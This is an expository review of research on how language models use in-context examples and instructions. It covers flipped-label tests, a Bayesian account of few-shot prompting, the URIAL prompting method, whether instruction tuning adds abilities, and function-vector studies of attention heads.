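### Newer models

All of those models are several generations old. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored against the true labels.

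| Task | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On film reviews, the model scored at about chance when given flipped examples, so it neither kept the ordinary meaning of the labels nor adopted the new one. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't redefine a label in models of this size. But one flipped example lowered scores on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered them by more than 40. The test used no more than eight examples and Wei and colleagues used 32, so more examples might have moved the model further towards the new meaning.

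The question-matching result looks more like the 2022 finding. Accuracy rose by 31 points even though every example had the wrong label, so the model must have gained something from the examples other than the rule their labels followed.

Other recent results vary by task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models relying on examples alone did very poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a navigation puzzle, and that fine-tuning worked much better. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model tested, including some with newer network designs, could learn flipped labels when the task depended on information in the prompt. Stored knowledge interferes less in such tasks. Part of the improvement from adding examples may also reflect a low starting point, since a model without examples will tend to give the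 ordinary label, which is scored as wrong in that test.

Instruction-tuned models can follow a complete reassignment of labels if the examples closely resemble the new input. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, using the 8 to 20 most similar texts from a labelled collection as examples. They scored the answers with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. When they moved every category's definition to a different label and relabelled the examples to match, Mistral 7B scored between 0.49 and 0.70 on the new scheme, compared with about 0.02 when the examples kept their old labels.

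Swapping only two labels in the examples also had a large effect. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, exchanging the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from about 0.8 to 0.40.

This doesn't mean the models had learned a general rule. The most common label made up between 53% and 76% of the retrieved examples, depending on the dataset, so a model could do well by repeating it. Mishra and colleagues tested that strategy without a language model by choosing the most common label among the same examples. On the two datasets where examples clearly helped Mistral, this recovered 74% to 93% of the gain. Examples chosen at random lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. So the kind of input still matters, and similar inputs also make the labels in the prompt more useful.

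The set of answers strongly affects newer base models as well. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used examples such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", but replaced the animal names with five nonsense words assigned at random, so there was no rule to learn. When a new description fitted a dog, four models with up to 8 billion parameters still gave the five words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and "dog" less than 0.2%.

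Models still use meaningful labels more easily than arbitrary ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, found that examples with abstract labels worked better than no examples but much worse than examples with meaningful labels. Examples without labels did worse than no examples, as they had in 2022.

Krishna Kumar, Liu, and Mishra and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion parameters, none of which was a reasoning model. A reasoning model might handle flipped labels quite differently, because it can write out "the labels here seem to be reversed" before answering.

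### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of why examples work at all. Sentences in a document usually share a topic and a format, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. In a few-shot prompt, the same inference identifies the task. The prediction is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

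```
p(output | prompt) = sum over tasks of
    p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)
```

Xie and colleagues express the same idea with an integral and call the task a "concept". Each example changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies a task's odds by how much more likely the example is under that task than under the alternatives.

Suppose a text begins with the name of a country. Before any examples, the probability that it is a list of capitals is 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that each pair such as "France: Paris" is five times as likely in a list of capitals as in the alternatives.

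| Examples seen | Odds for a list of capitals | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5 : 9 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 25 : 9 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 125 : 9 | 0.93 |

A single instruction can shift the same odds. If "Map a country to its capital city" is 25 times as likely to come before a list of capitals as before anything else, it shifts the odds as much as the two examples do. This ratio may be much lower for a base model than for an instruction-tuned one.

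The calculation also shows why such a list can't distinguish "capital" from "largest city". "France: Paris" is equally likely under both rules, so each pair of this kind leaves the odds between them unchanged.

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference finds the right task, given enough examples, in a simplified world where a hidden task generates each document. The main condition is that each example provides enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by placing unrelated examples side by side, which rarely happens in ordinary documents. Longer examples help because the input, like the label, carries evidence about the task. The team then trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden tasks. These models learned from examples in the prompt, but failed when the training text came from a single task or when the prompt used a task outside the original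 five.

#### How the theory fits the label experiments

Xie and Min compared the theory with the random-label result in a 2022 article for the Stanford AI Lab blog. They argued that inputs, answers and format all provide evidence about the task, so random labels remove only one source. The rest can be enough to identify the task as sentiment analysis, which the model can already do.

This is only part of the explanation, because a wrong label is also evidence against ordinary labelling. Suppose that 90% of labels are right under ordinary sentiment labelling and 50% under random labelling. A right label then multiplies the odds of ordinary labelling by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a wrong one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One of each multiplies them by 0.36. After 16 examples, half of them wrong, the odds of ordinary labelling have fallen by a factor of about 3,500.

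Even then, the model can remain accurate. If it gives ordinary labelling a weight of only 0.1, the correct label has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. That label is still the more probable one, so the model gets the item right, but with little confidence. Between them, Min and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy held up while confidence fell, which fits this pattern. The theory also predicts that the damage will grow with the number of examples, as Kossen and colleagues observed.

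Flipped labels are harder to explain. On the same figures, each flipped example favours a reversed rule over the ordinary one by 9 to 1, so seven examples would make the reversed rule more probable even if it started at odds of one to a million. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still at chance after eight, and Kossen and colleagues found that confidence levelled off with far more examples. Either these models give the reversed rule almost no prior probability, or they don't update as Bayes' rule requires.

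If examples can only select a task that the model already has, it is also hard to explain how a model learns a new rule. Xie and Min discuss an experiment in which GPT-3 learned an artificial scheme that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. They suggest that a model might combine familiar parts, in this case ordinary categories and the operation of permuting labels. That makes the theory more flexible but harder to test, since almost any new task can be described as a combination of old ones.

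The nonsense-word result counts against a version of the theory that allows only sensible tasks. Liu argues that it contradicts the theory itself, because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. But a Bayesian learner would use the nonsense words, because they carry a great deal of information about which words appear after the colon in this document, even though they carry none about dogs and cats.

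A more direct objection to the Bayesian account is that language models violate the martingale property, according to work described in *AutoElicit* (2024). When the order of the data doesn't matter, this property requires a learner's predictions to stay the same on average as it generates more data from them and adds that data to its context. A model whose predictions drift isn't performing exact Bayesian inference. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that a family of Bayesian predictors could describe the strategies of models trained on mixtures of tasks. The Bayesian account is most useful as an approximate guide to which evidence in a prompt matters, and much less reliable for calculating a particular model's answer.

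### Why format and style are easier to show

A writing style consists of many small choices, such as sentence length, contractions, greetings, punctuation and how much to explain. An instruction has to name each of these or cover them with a general word. "Friendly and brief" fits a one-line reply with an exclamation mark, and it also fits a warm paragraph of sixty words. Suppose that a company wants its replies to customers to look like this:

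```
Hi Sam, your refund went out today. It should reach you by Friday.
Hi Priya, we've changed the address. Nothing else to do.
```

The two replies show the greeting, the use of first names, the contractions, a length of about ten words, and that the company doesn't apologise or sign off. Few people would think to put all of this in an instruction, and some writers can recognise their own style but can't describe it. On the Bayesian account, every word of a reply is evidence about the kind of text it belongs to, so a few full replies can rule out many other styles, while one label at the end of a review provides much less evidence.

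The same applies to format. A date written as "05 Mar 2026" fixes the order, the leading zero and the month's abbreviation at once. The experiments support this part of the argument fairly directly. Min and colleagues found that examples lost nearly all their value without the paired format. The mathematics examples that ended in "So the answer is" led models to end their own answers that way.

The evidence on style is less direct, because the model only outputs a label in most of these experiments. The private-message test shows that models can learn from examples to tell two people's writing apart, but recognising a style is easier than writing in it. To test imitation, researchers would need to have the model write new messages with examples, with a description of the style, and with both, and then compare the results with messages the person wrote.

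Examples also don't show which of their features are intended. Both replies to customers begin with "Hi", and a model can't tell from them whether "Hello" would be wrong. Both deliver good news, so they give little guidance on how to refuse a refund. More varied examples would help, but some requirements are simpler to state. The instruction "Never promise a delivery date" takes five words, while even many replies without a date wouldn't show that the company forbids promising one.

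## What a model takes from instructions

A model can do well on a prompt that contains an instruction without using the instruction's meaning. The input, the list of possible answers and any examples also give information about the task, and together they may be enough. Testing the model with corrupted instructions can show how much their meaning contributes.

### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

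In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering "yes" or "no". They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds and inserted the same pairs of sentences into each.

| Kind of template | What accompanied the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" |
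| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | Nothing |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. When they also had labelled examples, every model did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates lowered some models' scores but not GPT-3's. Only the null templates were clearly worse for nearly every model.

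Most of these results provide little evidence about prompting, however, because Webson and Pavlick used the examples to update the weights of every model except GPT-3. Those models could learn the task from the examples, so they depended less on an instruction.

The tests without examples are more informative. Only the instruction-tuned T0 models did much better than chance. The strongest, T0++, scored higher with instructive templates than with any other kind. But it also scored 78% with "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the instructive templates. Since all the sentences were grammatical, a model that answered that question would have scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% when the sentences came with a complaint about English inflections.

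Two related sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" already suggest the intended task. If a model weighs all the evidence in the prompt, as the Bayesian account has it, one odd question may not outweigh the rest. Webson and Pavlick considered whether the models were ignoring the templates, but rejected this because some kinds of template led to consistently worse performance than others.

The answer words mattered more than the templates. ALBERT's median accuracy after training on 32 examples was 22.2 points lower when "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings. The smaller T0 model learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a correct instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

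### Which parts of a definition a model needs

Those templates were a sentence long at most. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) studied longer task definitions from a public collection of several hundred tasks. They sorted the text of every definition into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what each label means. Then they deleted one or more kinds from all the definitions, retrained the model on what was left, and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. Every prompt also contained two examples.

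These are the scores for the largest model, T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. The measure is ROUGE-L, the overlap with a reference answer.

| Definition in the prompt | Text kept | All tasks | Classification tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| Without secondary details of input and output | 56% | 52.2 | 66.7 |
| Without any description of the input | 67% | 51.6 | 64.9 |
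| Without label information | 80% | 43.9 | 55.3 |
| Complete, with the words shuffled | 100% | 48.6 | 64.1 |
| Only the task's category, domain, reasoning type and labels | – | 53.2 | 73.4 |
| None | 0% | 44.3 | 55.6 |

Deleting the label information from a definition lowered performance as much as deleting the whole definition. A form with four short entries worked about as well as the full text. T5-XL lost 6 points on classification without descriptions of the input, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that these descriptions are unnecessary is too strong for that model. The next smaller model improved without them, from 47.6 to 50.0 over all tasks, so T5-XL apparently used more of the text. The two examples probably also made some of the text redundant, because they showed what an input looked like.

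Yin and colleagues also used a program to shorten definitions, removing each phrase whose loss didn't lower the score on 100 cases. For T5-XL, the program removed 59% of the tokens, often leaving ungrammatical text, yet the score on fresh cases from the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. This shows that the model had been relying on only part of the text. Shorter definitions may not be better in general, though, because the program used labelled cases to fit each definition to the model.

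### Instructions made of random words

Shivagunde and colleagues applied their random-word test to two kinds of instruction, one at the top of the prompt and the other a short question after each input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" The full prompt also had four examples. The table gives average scores on ten datasets for five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Examples only | With real instructions | With random words |
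|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 28.1 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| OPT-30B | 38.3 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| OPT-30B, instruction-tuned | 49.0 | 67.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 49.1 | 64.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, instruction-tuned | 48.8 | 63.4 | 52.7 |

GPT2-XL gained almost as much from random words as from real instructions, probably because the same line before every answer marked where an answer belongs. When the real question followed the new input but none of the examples, GPT2-XL scored 13.3. Putting the question after just one example restored the score to 40.6. With random words in place of all the instructions, the same change raised the score from 0.6 to 33.0.

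Llama-2-70B gained 15 points from real instructions and nothing from random words, so it was using the meaning of the instructions. Instruction tuning more than doubled the benefit of real instructions for OPT-30B, from 7 points to 19. But it made almost no difference for Llama-2-70B, which suggests that a large base model may already use an instruction well once examples have established the format.

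### Following an instruction that goes against habit

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the instructions asked for a familiar task in the usual way. A model that recognises the task from the input will then seem to be following the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, removed this ambiguity for newer models by pairing each input with two instructions. One asked for the usual answer, and the other asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

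They then counted how often the model gave the usual answer anyway, looking only at items it had got right under the usual instruction:

failure rate = items with the correct usual answer both times / items with the correct usual answer under the usual instruction

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 arithmetic problems. When told to double the answer, it still gives the original answer to 45 of those 60, so its failure rate is 75%. The other 40 problems don't count, because a model that can't solve a problem will rarely give the original answer, whether or not it is told to double it. Including them would make a weak model look more compliant than it is.

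The study tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with their reasoning mode switched off. Each figure below is an average over three wordings of the instruction.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

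The smallest model could do the ordinary task, classifying 82% of the film reviews correctly, but it almost never reversed its answer when asked to, while the largest model usually did. Farajidizaji and Raina describe the failure rate of the two smallest models as approaching 100%, which matches the reading comprehension results but not the arithmetic ones. The smallest model's arithmetic figure is unreliable because it solved only about 9% of the 180 problems under the usual instruction.

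The results in the middle of the table depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on film reviews averaged 50% across the three versions of the instruction, but the standard deviation was 37 points, so the average describes none of them well.

A model can have a low failure rate without following the instruction. If told to double an answer, it may produce an unrelated number, which doesn't count as a failure, and the study doesn't report how often the doubled answer was right. This could explain why the 2-billion-parameter model seems much more compliant in arithmetic than in reading comprehension. By contrast, guessing would give a failure rate of about 25% on four-option questions and 50% on sentiment.

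The method separates the ability to do the usual task from the tendency to follow the instruction, but the unusual task is also harder. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tests, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so the model had to find the usual answer and reverse it without writing anything down. Some failures may occur because the model can't do both at once. Running the same test with the reasoning mode on would help show how many.

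### Showing a base model instructions being followed

Base models have a more basic difficulty with instructions. In tests by Shivagunde and colleagues, OPT-66B scored 0.7 out of 100 with a task instruction and no examples, and 43.7 when four examples were added. Examples of the task help, but someone has to write new ones for each task. Another approach is to show the model examples of other instructions being followed, since a document that contains several instructions and their answers is likely to continue the same way.

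In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2024) placed the same eight examples before every request. Each example had an instruction, an input and an output, and came from a different classification task. One instruction was to identify the speaker in a dialogue as "agent" or "customer". None of the eight tasks was among the 119 used for testing.

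The prefix improved the scores of base models by 34.58% on average and those of instruction-tuned models by 12.26%. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with the prefix did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it. The figure for tuned models covers only four OpenAI models. Ye and colleagues left out two other tuned families, OPT-IML and FLAN-T5, because the prefix had made them worse in preliminary tests.

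They then damaged the prefix, using GPT-3 and a set of 12 tasks.

| Prefix | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7 |
| Complete | 44.2 |
| Random sentences as inputs | 44.3 |
| Random words as outputs | 38.3 |
| Random text as instructions | 31.2 |
| Random text as instructions, plus a sentence listing the answer choices | 38.9 |

The instructions mattered a great deal, with the answer choices accounting for over half of their contribution, while the inputs didn't matter. Ye and colleagues suggest that because each example's output matches a choice named in its instruction, the model gives more weight to the instruction in the new task. This would explain why classification examples helped even when the new task was to write a title or a sentence. Examples from tasks similar to the new one did slightly worse, partly because the model sometimes copied their outputs.

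#### URIAL and the reply to it

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to turn a base model into a general assistant in this way. They first measured what tuning had changed. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they checked how the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words used in refusals.

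These percentages understate the difference, because at each step the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had already begun. The two models differed most in the first few tokens, which determine whether the text becomes an answer.

Lin and colleagues therefore tried to supply the opening and the style through the prompt. Their method, URIAL, uses a general description of a helpful assistant and three fixed questions with polished answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. Each answer first engages with the question, then gives details, often as a list, and ends with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5.

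Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a simple template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its instruction-tuned version scored 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did, 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues still thought that tuning might be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

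*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
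| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, URIAL matched tuning only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. On the newer models it did much worse than tuning, especially on follow-up questions.

Part of URIAL's success also came from always choosing the most probable token and discouraging repetition. With these sampling settings, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples or rules, against 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did well under almost any settings.

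Adding more good examples helped, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30. The answers in the examples also had to fit their questions. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of six example questions with the answer to another, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, because the mismatched replies taught the model to write about something else. Random labels did far less harm in Min and colleagues' classification tests, since a mismatched label is still one of the permitted answers.

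URIAL's examples each contained only one question and answer. Extending them with a second question partly remedied the poor follow-up scores, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score from 5.31 to 6.44. The tuned version scored 7.73.

### Does instruction tuning add an ability?

The success of these prompts supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it the format and style in which to use them. Experiments in which Hewitt and colleagues trained a base model on responses with the instructions deleted also support it.

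Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the idea by comparing tuned models given no examples in the prompt with base models that were given examples. They tuned Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2 on up to 37 tasks. Across the whole study, they tuned 90 models on various mixtures of tasks.

The scores of the tuned and prompted models were significantly correlated, so tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. The tuned models did best on tasks like those in their tuning data. On BIG-Bench tasks, which were unlike that data, they solved none that the base models couldn't solve with examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that pretraining sets the limits of what a tuned model can do.

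Some models were trained to write their own examples of a task before answering. The base model could use those examples on new tasks, which suggests that tuning had taught the tuned models to turn an instruction into the kind of evidence a base model needs.

The correlation is weak evidence for a limit, because it would be perfect even if tuning raised the score on every task by 20 points. The BIG-Bench result is more relevant, but it comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters, tuned on a few dozen tasks without reinforcement learning. It doesn't show what much longer post-training would do, such as the extended reinforcement learning that improved Olmo 3's instruction following.

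Examples in a prompt can also fail to prepare a model for follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues took a set of single-question examples and either placed them in the prompt or fine-tuned on them. On first answers, the two methods were about equal for Mistral-7B with up to 50 examples, and prompting was better for Llama-3.1-8B with up to 30. On follow-up questions, adding examples raised the scores with fine-tuning but lowered them with prompting, eventually below the base model's. The training data contained no follow-up questions, so the fine-tuned models had generalised beyond the format they were shown.

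The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. If it means doing a task under some prompt, most of the evidence favours the view that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach. But tuning added something that none of these prompts did if an ability means doing the task reliably in a long conversation or with ordinary sampling settings. Wei and colleagues found, using flipped labels, that tuning also changed what models learn from examples. Researchers have also looked for the difference inside the network. They moved function vectors, which are internal signals that make a model perform a task, into base models.

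### What an instruction can state that a few examples can't

An instruction can cover cases that none of the examples in a prompt contain. Suppose that 1% of a company's customer messages come from journalists, and the company wants those passed to its press office. The prompt's writer can state this rule in one sentence. Eight randomly chosen examples have only an 8% chance of including a message from a journalist (1 − 0.99⁸), and it would take 69 examples to make the chance slightly better than even.

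Prohibitions, such as the rule against promising a delivery date, are even harder to show with examples. If a fifth of replies would promise a date when the company allows it, eight replies without one are about six times as likely under a ban as without a ban (1 / 0.8⁸). A reader who initially saw a 1% chance of a ban would raise it to only about 6%. Reasons don't appear in ordinary examples at all. "Customers read these messages on a locked phone" explains why replies should be short, and also implies that they shouldn't contain private details.

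The evidence that models use such statements is indirect. The clearest support comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that removing label definitions lowered classification scores by 13 points when the labels had also appeared in the training tasks, even though two examples remained in the prompt. A familiar label such as "yes" can mean different things in different tasks, and two examples often weren't enough to show which meaning applied. Removing the list of labels lowered scores by 16 points when the labels were new and made no difference when they were familiar.

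Yin and colleagues mention earlier work in which lists of things to avoid helped less than definitions and examples. Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's written rules about being helpful, honest and harmless had no clear effect on a base model's MT-Bench score. But MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary requests, so a rule about refusing harmful ones had little chance to affect the score.

A prompt writer who thinks of an exception can also show it in an example. One of URIAL's three examples was a request for ways to torture a friend, with a reply that declined and suggested alternatives. When Lin and colleagues expanded the set to eight examples, including another on safety, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97 out of 5, but its helpfulness and depth scores fell slightly.

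## What happens inside the network

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of country-capital pairs can both lead a model to write "Cairo" after "Egypt:". The model might turn both prompts into the same internal signal for the task and use it to find the answer, or it might find the answer through a different process for each prompt. Researchers test this by recording activity inside the network during one run and inserting it into another. Their results suggest that the two processes are partly separate but share some components, and that the amount of sharing depends on which internal signal the researchers look for.

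### Attention heads and function vectors

A transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models, keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in the prompt. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe the change that one layer makes at the last token:

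```
new vector = old vector + m + a₁ + a₂ + ... + a_J
```

Here m comes from a component that works on one token at a time, and each a is the output of one attention head. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, combines information from those tokens according to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so anything the examples reveal about the task has to reach the last token through them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

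Todd and colleagues began with a simple test. They averaged the whole vector at the last token over many prompts with examples of antonyms, then added the average to a prompt that contained one new word and no examples. GPT-J gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the particular heads that carry the task:

1. Run prompts with ten examples of a task, keep those that the model answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
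2. Make the prompts uninformative by shuffling the answers among the examples.
3. Run a shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record the rise in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Do this for every head, and average the rise over prompts and tasks.
5. Keep the heads with the largest average rise, and add up their averages from step 1 for the task in question.

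The sum is the task's function vector. The rise in step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE:

CIE = p(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct | shuffled prompt)

In an invented example, the shuffled prompt pairs France with Lima, Japan with Paris and Peru with Tokyo, and the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.20 after "Egypt:". If replacing one head's output raises this to 0.22, the head's CIE on that prompt is 0.02. In real models, the strongest heads have effects of about this size, and most heads have almost none. Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B and 100 for Llama 2 70B.

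They then added the function vector about a third of the way up the network. The accuracies are averages over six tasks, including giving antonyms, capitals and plurals.

| Model | Input alone | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only items that the model had answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of that performance the vector restored.

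The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence saying what a word means, it gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the last layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector causes later layers to compute the answer rather than containing the answer itself.

If function-vector heads carry information about the task, disabling them should lower few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) confirmed this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks. Disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy substantially, and more so in larger models. They also disabled induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence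 of the current token. In models above a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had given induction heads the main role in in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to what each study measured. The 2022 paper compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, and the heads that affect that difference often have little effect on few-shot accuracy. Many function-vector heads did behave like induction heads early in training, so the two kinds are related.

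### Function vectors from instructions

All of these vectors came from examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from instructions as well and compared the two kinds. They tested 12 Llama and OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 short-answer tasks from the earlier work, including translating a word, picking the fruit from a list of animals, and capitalising a word's first letter.

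Davidson and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, to generate the instructions. They gave it examples of each task, and it produced roughly 200 short instructions and a similar number of longer ones. For each model and task, they kept the five instructions that worked best.

The second step of the procedure needed a new method because an instruction has no labels to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of text, each roughly as long as the instruction and roughly as probable under the model.

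| Replacement text | Example, in place of "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| A fragment of Wikipedia | "Based in Toledo ," |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" |

Random tokens and Wikipedia fragments remove any sign that there is a task, while an instruction for a different task removes only the information about which task it is. Davidson and colleagues found broadly similar attention heads with all three methods, so they averaged the results.

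With only the input in the prompt, accuracy was below 20%. Adding an instruction's function vector raised it to above 50% in the best models. This surprised Davidson and colleagues because people can describe a task in so many ways that the information might have been spread across too many heads for 20 to capture it. The vector still worked less well than the instruction itself, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 85.1% with the five chosen instructions.

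The vectors from instructions worked better in tuned models than in base models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gained much less than the others, partly because Davidson and colleagues added every vector about a third of the way through the model's layers. In this model that was layer 11 of 32, but its instruction vectors worked best at layer 15.

### Different heads, with some overlap

Davidson and colleagues listed the top 20 attention heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and tuned versions. The researchers concluded that the models mostly use different heads for examples and instructions.

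The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce. Two sets of 20 heads drawn at random from the 672 in the 3-billion-parameter model would share fewer than one head on average. Some of the excess may come from heads that help with almost any task, but the result rules out both fully separate mechanisms and a single common one.

The effect of instructions was also spread over more heads. In the four Llama models the study focused on, the average CIE of the top 20 heads for examples was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top 20 for instructions. For the top 100 heads, the ratio was only 1.8 to 3.4.

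Next, Davidson and colleagues built function vectors that mixed the two kinds of prompt. One version took the heads selected with instructions and summed their average outputs on prompts with examples, and the other did the reverse. Both were less accurate than ordinary function vectors, but the first usually lost less accuracy. The researchers inferred that instructions rely on heads with a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions, which would make learning from examples the more basic ability.

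They also cite the causal effects of the heads as support. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in thousandths.

| Heads | Average CIE on prompts with examples | Average CIE on prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for examples | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 3.7 | 6.7 |

The instruction heads have a larger effect on prompts with examples (3.7) than the example heads have on prompts with instructions (1.9). But the best heads also have larger effects on prompts with examples, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. The instruction heads have 25% of the best heads' effect on prompts with examples (3.7 / 14.7), and the example heads have 28% of the best heads' effect on prompts with instructions (1.9 / 6.7). In the other three main models, the same calculation favours the example heads more clearly. Davidson and colleagues reply to a similar worry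 by noting that the median head has a larger effect with instructions. However, the median head does almost nothing in either case, so its effect is weak evidence about the top 20 heads. The remaining evidence for the asymmetry is therefore the accuracy of the mixed vectors.

Adding both function vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. Part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector in roughly the right direction, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. But doubling one vector was less often as good as combining the two when Davidson and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, or tested a vector on the kind of prompt it hadn't come from, so some of the benefit probably comes from the two vectors carrying different information.

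Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found a similar separation with a different method. They gave every head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an adjustable gate that could weaken its output, then searched for gate settings that made the model fail with examples but succeed with an instruction, or the reverse. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test task.

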